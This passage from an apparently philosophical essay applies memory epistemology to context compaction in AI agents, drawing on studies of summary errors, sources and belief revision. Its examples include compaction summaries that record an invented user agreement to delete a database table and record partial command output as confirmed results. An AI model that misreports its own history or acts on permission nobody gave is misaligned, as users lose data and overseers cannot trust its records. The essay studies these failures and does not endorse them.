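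The coding agent's case is harder because its users send messages while it works. The filter would probably delete (e), but it would also delete a true record of an agreement if those messages did not count as a source. Min and Chen acknowledge that earlier user messages would have to count as a source in such conversations, which they did not test.

### Sound reasoning without a source, and a source without a result

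Suppose an agent had itself proved a lemma like Burge's, that n is even if n² is even. No app would have returned the lemma, so the first summary to include it would contain an unsupported entry, which the filter would probably delete. A follower of Burge would object that the proof warrants the lemma and that memory can preserve it as well as it preserves a figure from a file. Min and Chen say that they are judging where an entry came from, not whether the reasoning was good. Their 17.9% therefore combines conclusions that the agent had already reached, perhaps soundly, with statements that first appeared in the summary, and only the latter are a problem for preservationists.

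*Slipstream*, by Chen and colleagues, proposes a method that comes closer to separating the two. The agent keeps working from its full history while a model writes the summary. A language model acting as a judge then checks the summary against the agent's latest steps, to see whether it preserves what the agent was trying to do and the facts the agent relied on, including its own conclusions. The lemma would pass if the agent had used it in those steps. The method raised accuracy on coding and web-search tasks by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction.

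The check would catch (e) only if the deletion mattered soon. During each compaction, the agent completed an average of 2.1 steps on search tasks and 3.7 on coding tasks. Most errors became apparent within that time, but an agent that planned to delete the table at the end of its task might take four steps without doing anything that conflicted with (e).

Chen and colleagues also found that about 90% of compaction failures came from omissions, which seems to conflict with Min and Chen's finding that most failures followed a specific entry. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they may also have classified similar errors differently. For example, the entry about Leslie's movies gives the agent a new instruction, to send the whole list, only because the model left out the restriction to titles she had requested. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case that they do not count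 as an omission. An agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the summary said to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

An entry can also have a source and still be badly supported. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (July 2026) documents cases in which the coding agent Claude Code ran a command that timed out before finishing. Its summaries recorded the partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on those results without checking them, even after a change of model. The report attributes this to treating on-screen output as if the program had saved it. Suppose a script prints "9,000 rows copied" but is stopped before it saves any of them. A summary entry repeating that line has a source, so a filter that checks for sources would keep it, even though the new database has none of those rows.

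### Constructive memory

Human memory adds content too. In boundary extension, people remember a photograph as showing more of the scene than it did. In one experiment, many people who had spent time in an office later remembered books that were not there. Michaelian (2011) argues in *Generative memory* that such errors come from processes that usually give accurate results. When a person forms a memory, she selects some details, keeps the gist, and interprets it using what she already knows. When she recalls the event, she infers what probably happened from what she stored and her general knowledge.

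Michaelian concludes that a person can remember more than she originally perceived if her memory system is reliable and the content does not go "too far beyond" what she first experienced and stored. Together with Goldman's reliabilism, this implies that memory can produce new content and a justified belief in it. The entry "Two tables remain to be copied" goes only slightly beyond the record, so it would meet both conditions if the model usually gets such things right.

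Michaelian attributes part of memory's reliability to source monitoring, in which people judge where a memory came from by features such as its vividness. These judgments are usually right, because memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones. A model writing a summary has better evidence of where its information came from, because the record shows which messages came from the user, the tools and the model itself. But the agent that continues from a flat summary has no such evidence, so any source monitoring has to happen while the model is writing the summary.

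Salvaggio, in *The Justification of Reconstructive and Reproductive Memory Beliefs*, calls memory reproductive when it returns roughly what a person stored, and reconstructive when it builds a belief at the time of recall. Salvaggio accepts preservationism for reproduced beliefs but considers it incomplete, because it leaves no way for a reconstructed belief to be justified if the person never held it before. On Salvaggio's account, a reconstructed belief is justified the way an inference is. The person must be justified in every belief that went into it, and the process must usually give true results from true inputs.

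In an example adapted from Salvaggio, someone reads in a satirical newspaper that graduate students have gone back to typewriters. He knows it is a joke but believes it anyway, and later forgets where he read it. When he tries to recall an office he once visited, he uses this belief and seems to remember a typewriter there. Salvaggio counts the memory as unjustified, however vivid it is, because one of its inputs was unjustified. By the same standard, the summary entry "Two tables remain to be copied" is warranted if the agent was warranted in believing that there were eight tables and that it had copied six.

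### Whether compaction creates the new warrant

Jordi Fernández objects to Michaelian's use of boundary extension in *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (The Brains Blog, 2019). He argues that if reliability justifies a person's belief about the unseen edge of a scene when she remembers it, it would have justified the same belief when she was looking at the scene. Memory would then have given her a new belief without a new justification.

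Miyazono and Tooming (2023) turn this into a general dilemma in *On the Putative Epistemic Generativity of Memory and Imagination*. Suppose Naomi saw three trees beside a road and remembers five. If her belief in the other two is unjustified, memory has generated no justification. If it is justified, she could probably have inferred at the roadside that the row continued. In their later paper, Tooming and Miyazono set two conditions for memory to truly generate justification. Memory must justify the belief now, and the person must have had no earlier prima facie justification for it from any other source, whether or not she formed the belief then.

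Tooming and Miyazono think that some human memories meet both conditions. In an experiment by Brent Strickland and Frank Keil, people watched videos of someone kicking a ball, some of which left out the moment of contact. When such a video went on to show the ball in flight, 74% of viewers later said they had seen the contact, compared with 51% when it showed something irrelevant instead. Tooming and Miyazono suggest that memory fills such gaps with information that ordinary inference cannot use. If so, the viewers could not have reached the same belief earlier by reasoning.

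Compaction is unlikely to meet the second condition when an agent's own model writes the summary. The same model had the same history in its context one step earlier, and could have counted the remaining tables then if asked. The instruction to summarise prompted it to draw a conclusion that its evidence already supported. The entry is therefore new and warranted, but compaction did not create the warrant. Preservationists can accept this if they allow warrant for what the agent was in a position to believe, as well as for what it did believe.

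Fernández defends generativism in another way. On his view, a memory represents its own origin, so remembering a red door includes representing that the memory comes from having seen one. The original experience could not have represented this, since the memory did not exist yet. Remembering the door therefore justifies the belief that the memory comes from having seen it, which nothing could have justified earlier.

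This new warrant concerns only where the memory came from. It would not help the agent decide how many tables remain, and most of the five entries don't include their origin. The video experiment also shows that people can be wrong about where a memory came from. The viewers correctly believed that someone had kicked the ball, but they had not seen the contact, as they thought they had.

### Leaving out detail

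Forgetting part of a belief can make what remains more likely to be true. In *Knowledge From Forgetting*, Bernecker and Grundmann (2019) argue for generativism from the fact that memory often omits some of the information it stored. Assuming a broadly reliabilist theory, they conclude that memory can produce justified beliefs from unjustified ones alone.

For example, suppose that before compaction the agent believed the memory leak was at line 212 of the cache module. Out of 100 diagnoses like this one (the figures are invented), 55 have the right line, 35 have the right module but the wrong line, and 10 have the wrong module. In the summary, the model writes "The leak is in the cache module" and leaves out the line.

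| Statement | True in 100 similar cases |
|---|---|
| The leak is at line 212 of the cache module. | 55 |
| The leak is in the cache module. | 55 + 35 = 90 |

If a belief needs a probability of 0.8 to be warranted, the agent had an unwarranted belief before compaction and has a warranted one afterwards. The new belief is less useful, since the agent has to search a whole module, but the agent is less likely to look in the wrong place.

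The example does not refute the anti-generation thesis, which compares the warrant for one belief at two times. The statement about the module was also 90% likely before compaction, although the agent believed something more specific. The example is a problem for Salvaggio, who requires every input belief to be justified. If the model derived the module from the unjustified belief about line 212, the new belief fails that requirement even though it is 90% likely. Salvaggio could reply that the model should derive it from the profiling results, which support it directly.

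Leaving out detail is safe only when the original statement implies the shorter one. If the leak is at line 212 of the cache module, it must be in the cache module, so the shorter statement is at least as probable as the original. Dropping a hedge makes a statement riskier, and so does dropping a restriction from an instruction. For example, "Remove the function from this file" does not imply "Remove the function everywhere."

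Michaelian argues in *The Epistemology of Forgetting* (2010) that normal human forgetting comes close to a virtue, somewhere between remembering too much and forgetting too much. Someone writing a compaction instruction could aim for a similar balance by letting the model drop details but telling it to keep every word that limits a claim or a request.

### How entry (e) might have come about

Suppose the agent noted that it might delete the old table as a last step, after copying the data. Separately, it asked the user whether to copy the customer records first, and she replied, "Agreed." When the model wrote the summary, it recorded her reply as agreement to the deletion.

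People make similar mistakes. In an example from Tooming and Miyazono, Naomi once ate a chicken sandwich at Popeyes and once ate a cheeseburger at McDonald's, and now remembers eating a chicken sandwich at McDonald's. They judge that this memory does not justify her belief. Like the agent, which had only considered the deletion, people can also imagine an event and later remember it as real. In an experiment Salvaggio describes, 30% of people in one group falsely remembered having a medical procedure after imagining it.

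On Salvaggio's account, (e) fails because of how the model combined its inputs. The agent was warranted in believing that it had considered the deletion and that the user had agreed to something. But inferring from those beliefs that the user agreed to the deletion is unreliable, even when both are true. Michaelian could add that (e) goes too far beyond the record, since it adds a separate event rather than extending the edge of a scene that someone saw. He admits that the limit is vague, but (e) is not a borderline case.

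Fernández can deny that (e) is a memory, since no perception of an agreement led to it. Otherwise, the theory might seem to give (e) a kind of warrant that entry (a), the 30-second timeout, lacks, just because the words "as agreed" state an origin. But the agent can't tell from the summary that the agreement was invented, so those words may make it more confident when they should make it check the record.

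The deletion might still be a good idea. Perhaps nobody needs the old table, and perhaps the user would have agreed if the agent had asked. Either fact could give the agent a reason to propose the deletion, but neither would be evidence that the user had already permitted it.

### Reliable at what?

Any theory that ties warrant to reliability has to say which process must be reliable. In an invented example, a model's summaries contain 1,000 entries. Of these, 950 are file names, dates and other routine matters, and 98% of those are correct. The other 50 report that a user agreed to something, and only 30 of those are correct. Overall, 96% of the entries are correct. If warrant depended on the overall rate, the agent could be 96% confident of (e), even though only 60% of entries like it are correct. Adding another 950 file names and dates would raise the overall rate to 97% but give the agent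 no more reason to believe that the user agreed.

The opposite mistake is to define the process so narrowly that it covers only one entry. Its success rate is then either 0% or 100%, so every true entry counts as warranted. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding how broadly to define the process the generality problem for reliabilism.

A sensible way to divide a summary's entries would be by the process that produced them. In OpenClaw, a program checks the last ten messages for identifiers that the model left out of the summary and adds up to 12 of them. The model writes most of the other entries, some by restating a message and some by reasoning about what to do next. These processes go wrong in different ways, so a good record at copying file names is little evidence of how well a model reports what a user wanted.

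Min and Chen's results by section support such a division, although they measured how many entries had a source, not how many were true. They checked correctness only for decisions and to-do items, about 92% of which were correct. That accuracy may be good enough for a step the agent can undo, but not for deleting a table.

Reliability also varies with the kind of task. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had twelve models shorten agents' histories to about a tenth of their length. With the full history, the agents had solved every task in all three attempts. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve overall, they solved 81.2% of coding tasks, 62.0% of web-search tasks and 40.0% of tasks in a simulated company workspace. The rates differ partly because a coding agent's progress is saved in its files, while a search agent's findings may exist only in its context.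 The figures therefore reflect both how accurate the summary is and how much each kind of agent depends on it.

The relevant figure for (e) is how often an agent's summaries are right when they report a user's permission. A developer could measure this by comparing such entries with the user's messages, which are usually a small part of the record. An agent without that figure has no good reason to treat "as agreed" as permission, and it could ask the user in one message.

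## What if the forgotten ground is later discredited?

Entry (e) was wrong when the model wrote it, but the evidence for an entry can also be discredited later. Suppose that some hours after compaction, the coding agent reads a notice that the current version of its profiler, the tool that measures how much memory each part of a program uses, often attributes memory use to the wrong module. All the evidence for entry (b), which places the memory leak in the cache module, came from that profiler, but the summary doesn't mention that evidence. The notice discredits the forgotten evidence but gives no sign that the leak is elsewhere. Does (b) lose whatever warrant it had kept?

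### Brown's textbook

Frise uses a case of this kind against the retention thesis:

1. Brown read a textbook called United States History and came to believe something on the strength of it. Her belief was justified.
2. She still holds the belief but has forgotten the evidence and where she found it. According to the retention thesis, the belief is still prima facie justified.
3. She now learns that United States History is mostly false. If she remembered her source, this would defeat her justification.
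4. Either the news defeats her justification anyway, or it doesn't.
5. If it does, she loses her justification through news that seems to her to have nothing to do with the belief.
6. If it doesn't, the belief keeps the justification it got from the book even after she has learned not to trust the book.

Frise illustrates how odd this loss would be by giving Brown an otherwise identical twin who learned the same thing from a different textbook, *American History*. Both hear that *United States History* is unreliable. Only Brown would lose her justification, though neither can see any reason to reconsider. It is also hard to say what Brown should now believe instead, since the news gives her no apparent reason to suspend judgement. And because people remember their sources badly, many beliefs would lose their justification without anyone noticing each time a book or website was found to be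 unreliable.

Two coding agents might write identical summaries, read the same notice and carry on in the same way, even if one had used the faulty profiler and the other a sound one. Only the first would have lost its warrant for (b).

### Accepting that the warrant is lost

Frise cites Naylor and Senor as holding that discrediting forgotten evidence does defeat the justification that came from it. Their best defence is that, for consistency, forgotten evidence that still supports a belief should also still be open to attack. They can also say that Brown's belief is unjustified but that it is reasonable for her not to reconsider it, as Owens said of his own belief about Hitler's death.

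People can lose something without realising it. A woman who has forgotten which company insures her house may read that the company has collapsed and not realise that she is no longer covered. But the collapse ended her cover, whether or not she read about it. Brown's justification is supposed to survive until she learns about the textbook, and it is puzzling that learning this should matter if she can't connect it with her belief. Naylor and Senor could say that she was never justified, because the book was faulty, but that would conflict with their view that a person can be justified by evidence that later turns out to be misleading.

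### Accepting that the warrant survives

McGrath thinks that learning a forgotten source is unreliable doesn't make it rational to give up the belief. In his example, a family friend, Mr. X, told you when you were a child that Florence Nightingale pushed for medical reforms during the Crimean War. You have forgotten who told you, and you now learn that Mr. X is unreliable. Frise lists Gilbert Harman on the same side as McGrath. A preservationist can agree with them if she thinks Mr. X's word mattered only when you formed the belief.

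This verdict is easy to confuse with the more doubtful view that it is rational to keep a belief after being told that its original grounds were inadequate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, people tend to keep such beliefs, and some philosophers have argued that this is rational. Harman is one of them, but *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues against him that it is irrational. A person who knows that her belief rested on the discredited evidence has a reason to reconsider it. You have no such reason in the case of Mr. X, so McGrath could be right about that case even if Harman is wrong.

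Frise has two objections to letting the warrant survive. One is that it protects old beliefs in a way that seems arbitrary. If Brown formed a belief from United States History today, knowing its reputation, that belief would be unjustified, yet her old belief from the same book would still be justified. He calls this grandfathering. The other is that Brown's ignorance protects her belief, and the less she knows about its source, the better protected it is. Many preservationists criticise rival theories for letting a belief gain justification when its holder forgets a reason against it. They could hardly keep making that criticism if forgetting also helped protect beliefs on their own theory.

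The charge of grandfathering has a good answer. Someone who reads the book today knows that it is her only evidence. Brown doesn't know this about her old belief, which she might also have picked up from a teacher or a documentary. The two beliefs differ in status because of this difference in information.

The old belief is also open to criticism. Frise describes a higher-order defeater, which is information that a person's total evidence for a belief, whatever it was, did not support that belief. For example, a developer who has the full transcript might tell the coding agent, "Every leak diagnosis you made yesterday relied on the faulty profiler." The agent would then have a reason to doubt (b), even though it had forgotten using the profiler.

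The objection about ignorance is harder to answer. If leaving out sources shields an agent's conclusions from correction, an agent with a worse summary can keep more of its warrant. Preservationists can reply that keeping warrant isn't the only thing that matters, but they still have to give up the principle that forgetting never helps.

McGrath suggests a compromise, though he does not apply it to discredited evidence. Burge distinguishes a hearer's own warrant from the speaker's, as with Rick and Sally, and McGrath asks why we shouldn't distinguish a person's present and past warrants in the same way. Brown's entitlement to keep her belief would then depend only on what is available to her now, and her past warrants would help determine whether she has knowledge. The news about the textbook could show that she lacks knowledge but leave her entitled to believe. McGrath recognises that Burge's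 argument about long proofs, if sound, rules out this compromise, because on that argument the original warrant itself must carry over. The compromise also gives present-evidence theorists most of what they want, because it makes entitlement depend on the present.

### How much the notice should worry the agent

On the present-evidence view, the profiling runs stopped supporting (b) when they left the agent's context, so the notice can't remove their support. The notice matters only if it makes the entry itself less trustworthy. Brown has no reason to link her belief with the textbook, so both she and her twin may keep the belief. The view therefore avoids the dilemma.

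The coding agent is better placed than Brown because it could guess that (b) came from a profiler, which programmers often use to find memory leaks. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of every 100 such diagnoses come from the profiler and 40 from reading the code. Diagnoses from a sound profiler are right 90% of the time, those from the faulty version 30%, and those from reading the code 80%. Before the notice, the agent should be 86% confident of an entry that gives no source (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80%). Afterwards, it should be 50% confident (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80%).

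| What the entry records | Confidence before the notice | Confidence after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis only | 86% | 50% |
| The diagnosis, "found with the profiler" | 90% | 30% |
| The diagnosis, "found by reading the code" | 80% | 80% |

An agent without sources should respond to the notice, but under levelling it must respond the same way to every leak diagnosis in its summary.

### Programs that record their reasons

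AI researchers argued about whether a reasoner should keep the reasons for its beliefs long before language models existed. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) defends a kind of program he had developed in the 1970s. It stores each conclusion with the beliefs that must be present for it to hold and those that must be absent. For example, it might conclude that the leak is in the cache module because three runs pointed there and there is no sign that the profiler is faulty. Once the notice about the profiler arrives, the program withdraws the conclusion unless it has another reason that doesn't depend on the profiler.

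Harman objected that people don't keep track of their reasons like this. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that the benefit is small because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant the reasoner should be to give them up. Doyle replies that a useful program need not imitate people, and that keeping such a ranking up to date would probably take at least as much effort if it contained the same information as the reasons.

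He also separates two ideas that his critics had treated as one: the requirement that a belief always rest on a reason the system can produce, and the practice of recording reasons to help explain and revise beliefs. A system can record its reasons and consult them only when convenient, without giving up every belief whose reasons it has lost.

### Two corrections in a long history

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested what happens to a trail of sources when a model compresses it. The history was 25,254 tokens long and contained two corrections, but the model that had to use it could take in only 6,144 tokens. It received either a summary written by a model or about 5,579 tokens of entries that a program had selected from a complete record of what depended on what. The selected entries included the 6 references it needed and 10 irrelevant ones. The model had to recover the exact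 set of items behind the second correction. Salas ran 40 matched trials for each kind of summary.

| Summary | Exact recovery from the summary | Exact recovery from the record |
|---|---|---|
| By a leading model, 800 tokens | 1 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| By a smaller model, 800 tokens | 7 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| By a smaller model, 400 tokens | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

When Salas rewrote the selected entries as ordinary prose, the model again succeeded in all 40 trials, so the structured format was not what helped. This result is compatible with Kwon's finding that labelled fields survive compression better than asides, because nobody compressed Salas's prose after writing it.

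The comparison was uneven because the selection from the record was about seven times as long as the longest summary. It shows that a model can't reconstruct sources that a short summary has dropped, but not that a longer summary would also have dropped them. With a short history, the model recovered everything in both conditions. In a later test, a small model compacted a history of about 6,160 tokens to fit a limit of 4,096, and the compacted version still led to the right decision in all three runs.

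Another of Salas's experiments is closer to the profiler case. An agent had finished six tasks when a new version of a privacy policy changed the proof required for one of them. In each of three runs, a system with a record of what each task depended on repeated only the affected task, while a system without one repeated all six to be safe. Both ended with work that met the new policy. Salas supplied the news of the change and the list of dependencies, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would notice a change or record its dependencies correctly.

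### When the citation is only part of the evidence

A record of sources can also mislead if it is incomplete. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that models had written from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Each memory cited the passages it came from. They had models judge every memory twice, once against the cited passages alone and once with up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation. A memory passed only if the evidence supported everything in it, including any connection between facts. Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 96% of them.

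| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Citations not sufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Supported by citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Supported with the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

A check of citations alone would therefore have rejected more than a quarter of all the memories even though the conversations supported them. About a fifth still lacked support after the wider search, though the search may have missed some of their evidence.

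Citations can also make an inaccurate memory look well supported. In one conversation, Tim said he was learning the violin and had played the piano for about four months. The stored memory was that he had been learning the violin for about four months. This memory passed when it was checked against its citations, but failed when the judges saw more of the conversation.

More evidence didn't reliably help models catch such errors. Liu and Zhao asked three models to decide which memories to store, and depending on the model and method, they accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones. Seeing the wider history made all three better at keeping sound memories with incomplete citations, but made two of them accept more unsupported memories. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox. Sound memories often combine facts from several places, but a model that finds several plausible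 facts may miss that nothing connects them. A more detailed check, which required the models to confirm four additional true statements, cut one model's acceptance of sound memories from 93.3% to 2.6%.

These results complicate the advice to give (b) a source. Suppose the summary included "found with the profiler" but left out that the agent had also found a fault in the cache module's code that would explain the leak. After reading the notice, the agent might drop a conclusion it still had good reason to hold. Doyle's program would keep the conclusion because an independent reason remained, but only if someone had recorded that reason.

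### A condition of warrant or of correction?

On the strictest answer, a belief needs a reason the believer can still produce. Doyle attributes this requirement to the foundations approach. Harman rejects it because most of what people believe would fail it, and Burge and McGrath reject it too. Naylor and Senor require that the person once had good evidence, but not that she can still trace it. A present-evidence theorist can also accept an entry without a source, though a recorded source may change how confident the agent should be.

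Liu and Zhao's figures support these more permissive views, at least if the requirement is that a memory's own citations establish it. Many memories that failed this test had good support elsewhere in the conversation. Salas likewise distinguishes reaching the right result from being able to show what it rested on, and the two systems that responded to the new privacy policy differed only in their ability to show this.

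A traceable source is therefore better seen as necessary for correcting mistakes efficiently than as necessary for warrant. If the model had added "found with the profiler" to (b), the belief would have been no better supported on the day it was written, but the agent would have known which entry to recheck when the notice arrived.
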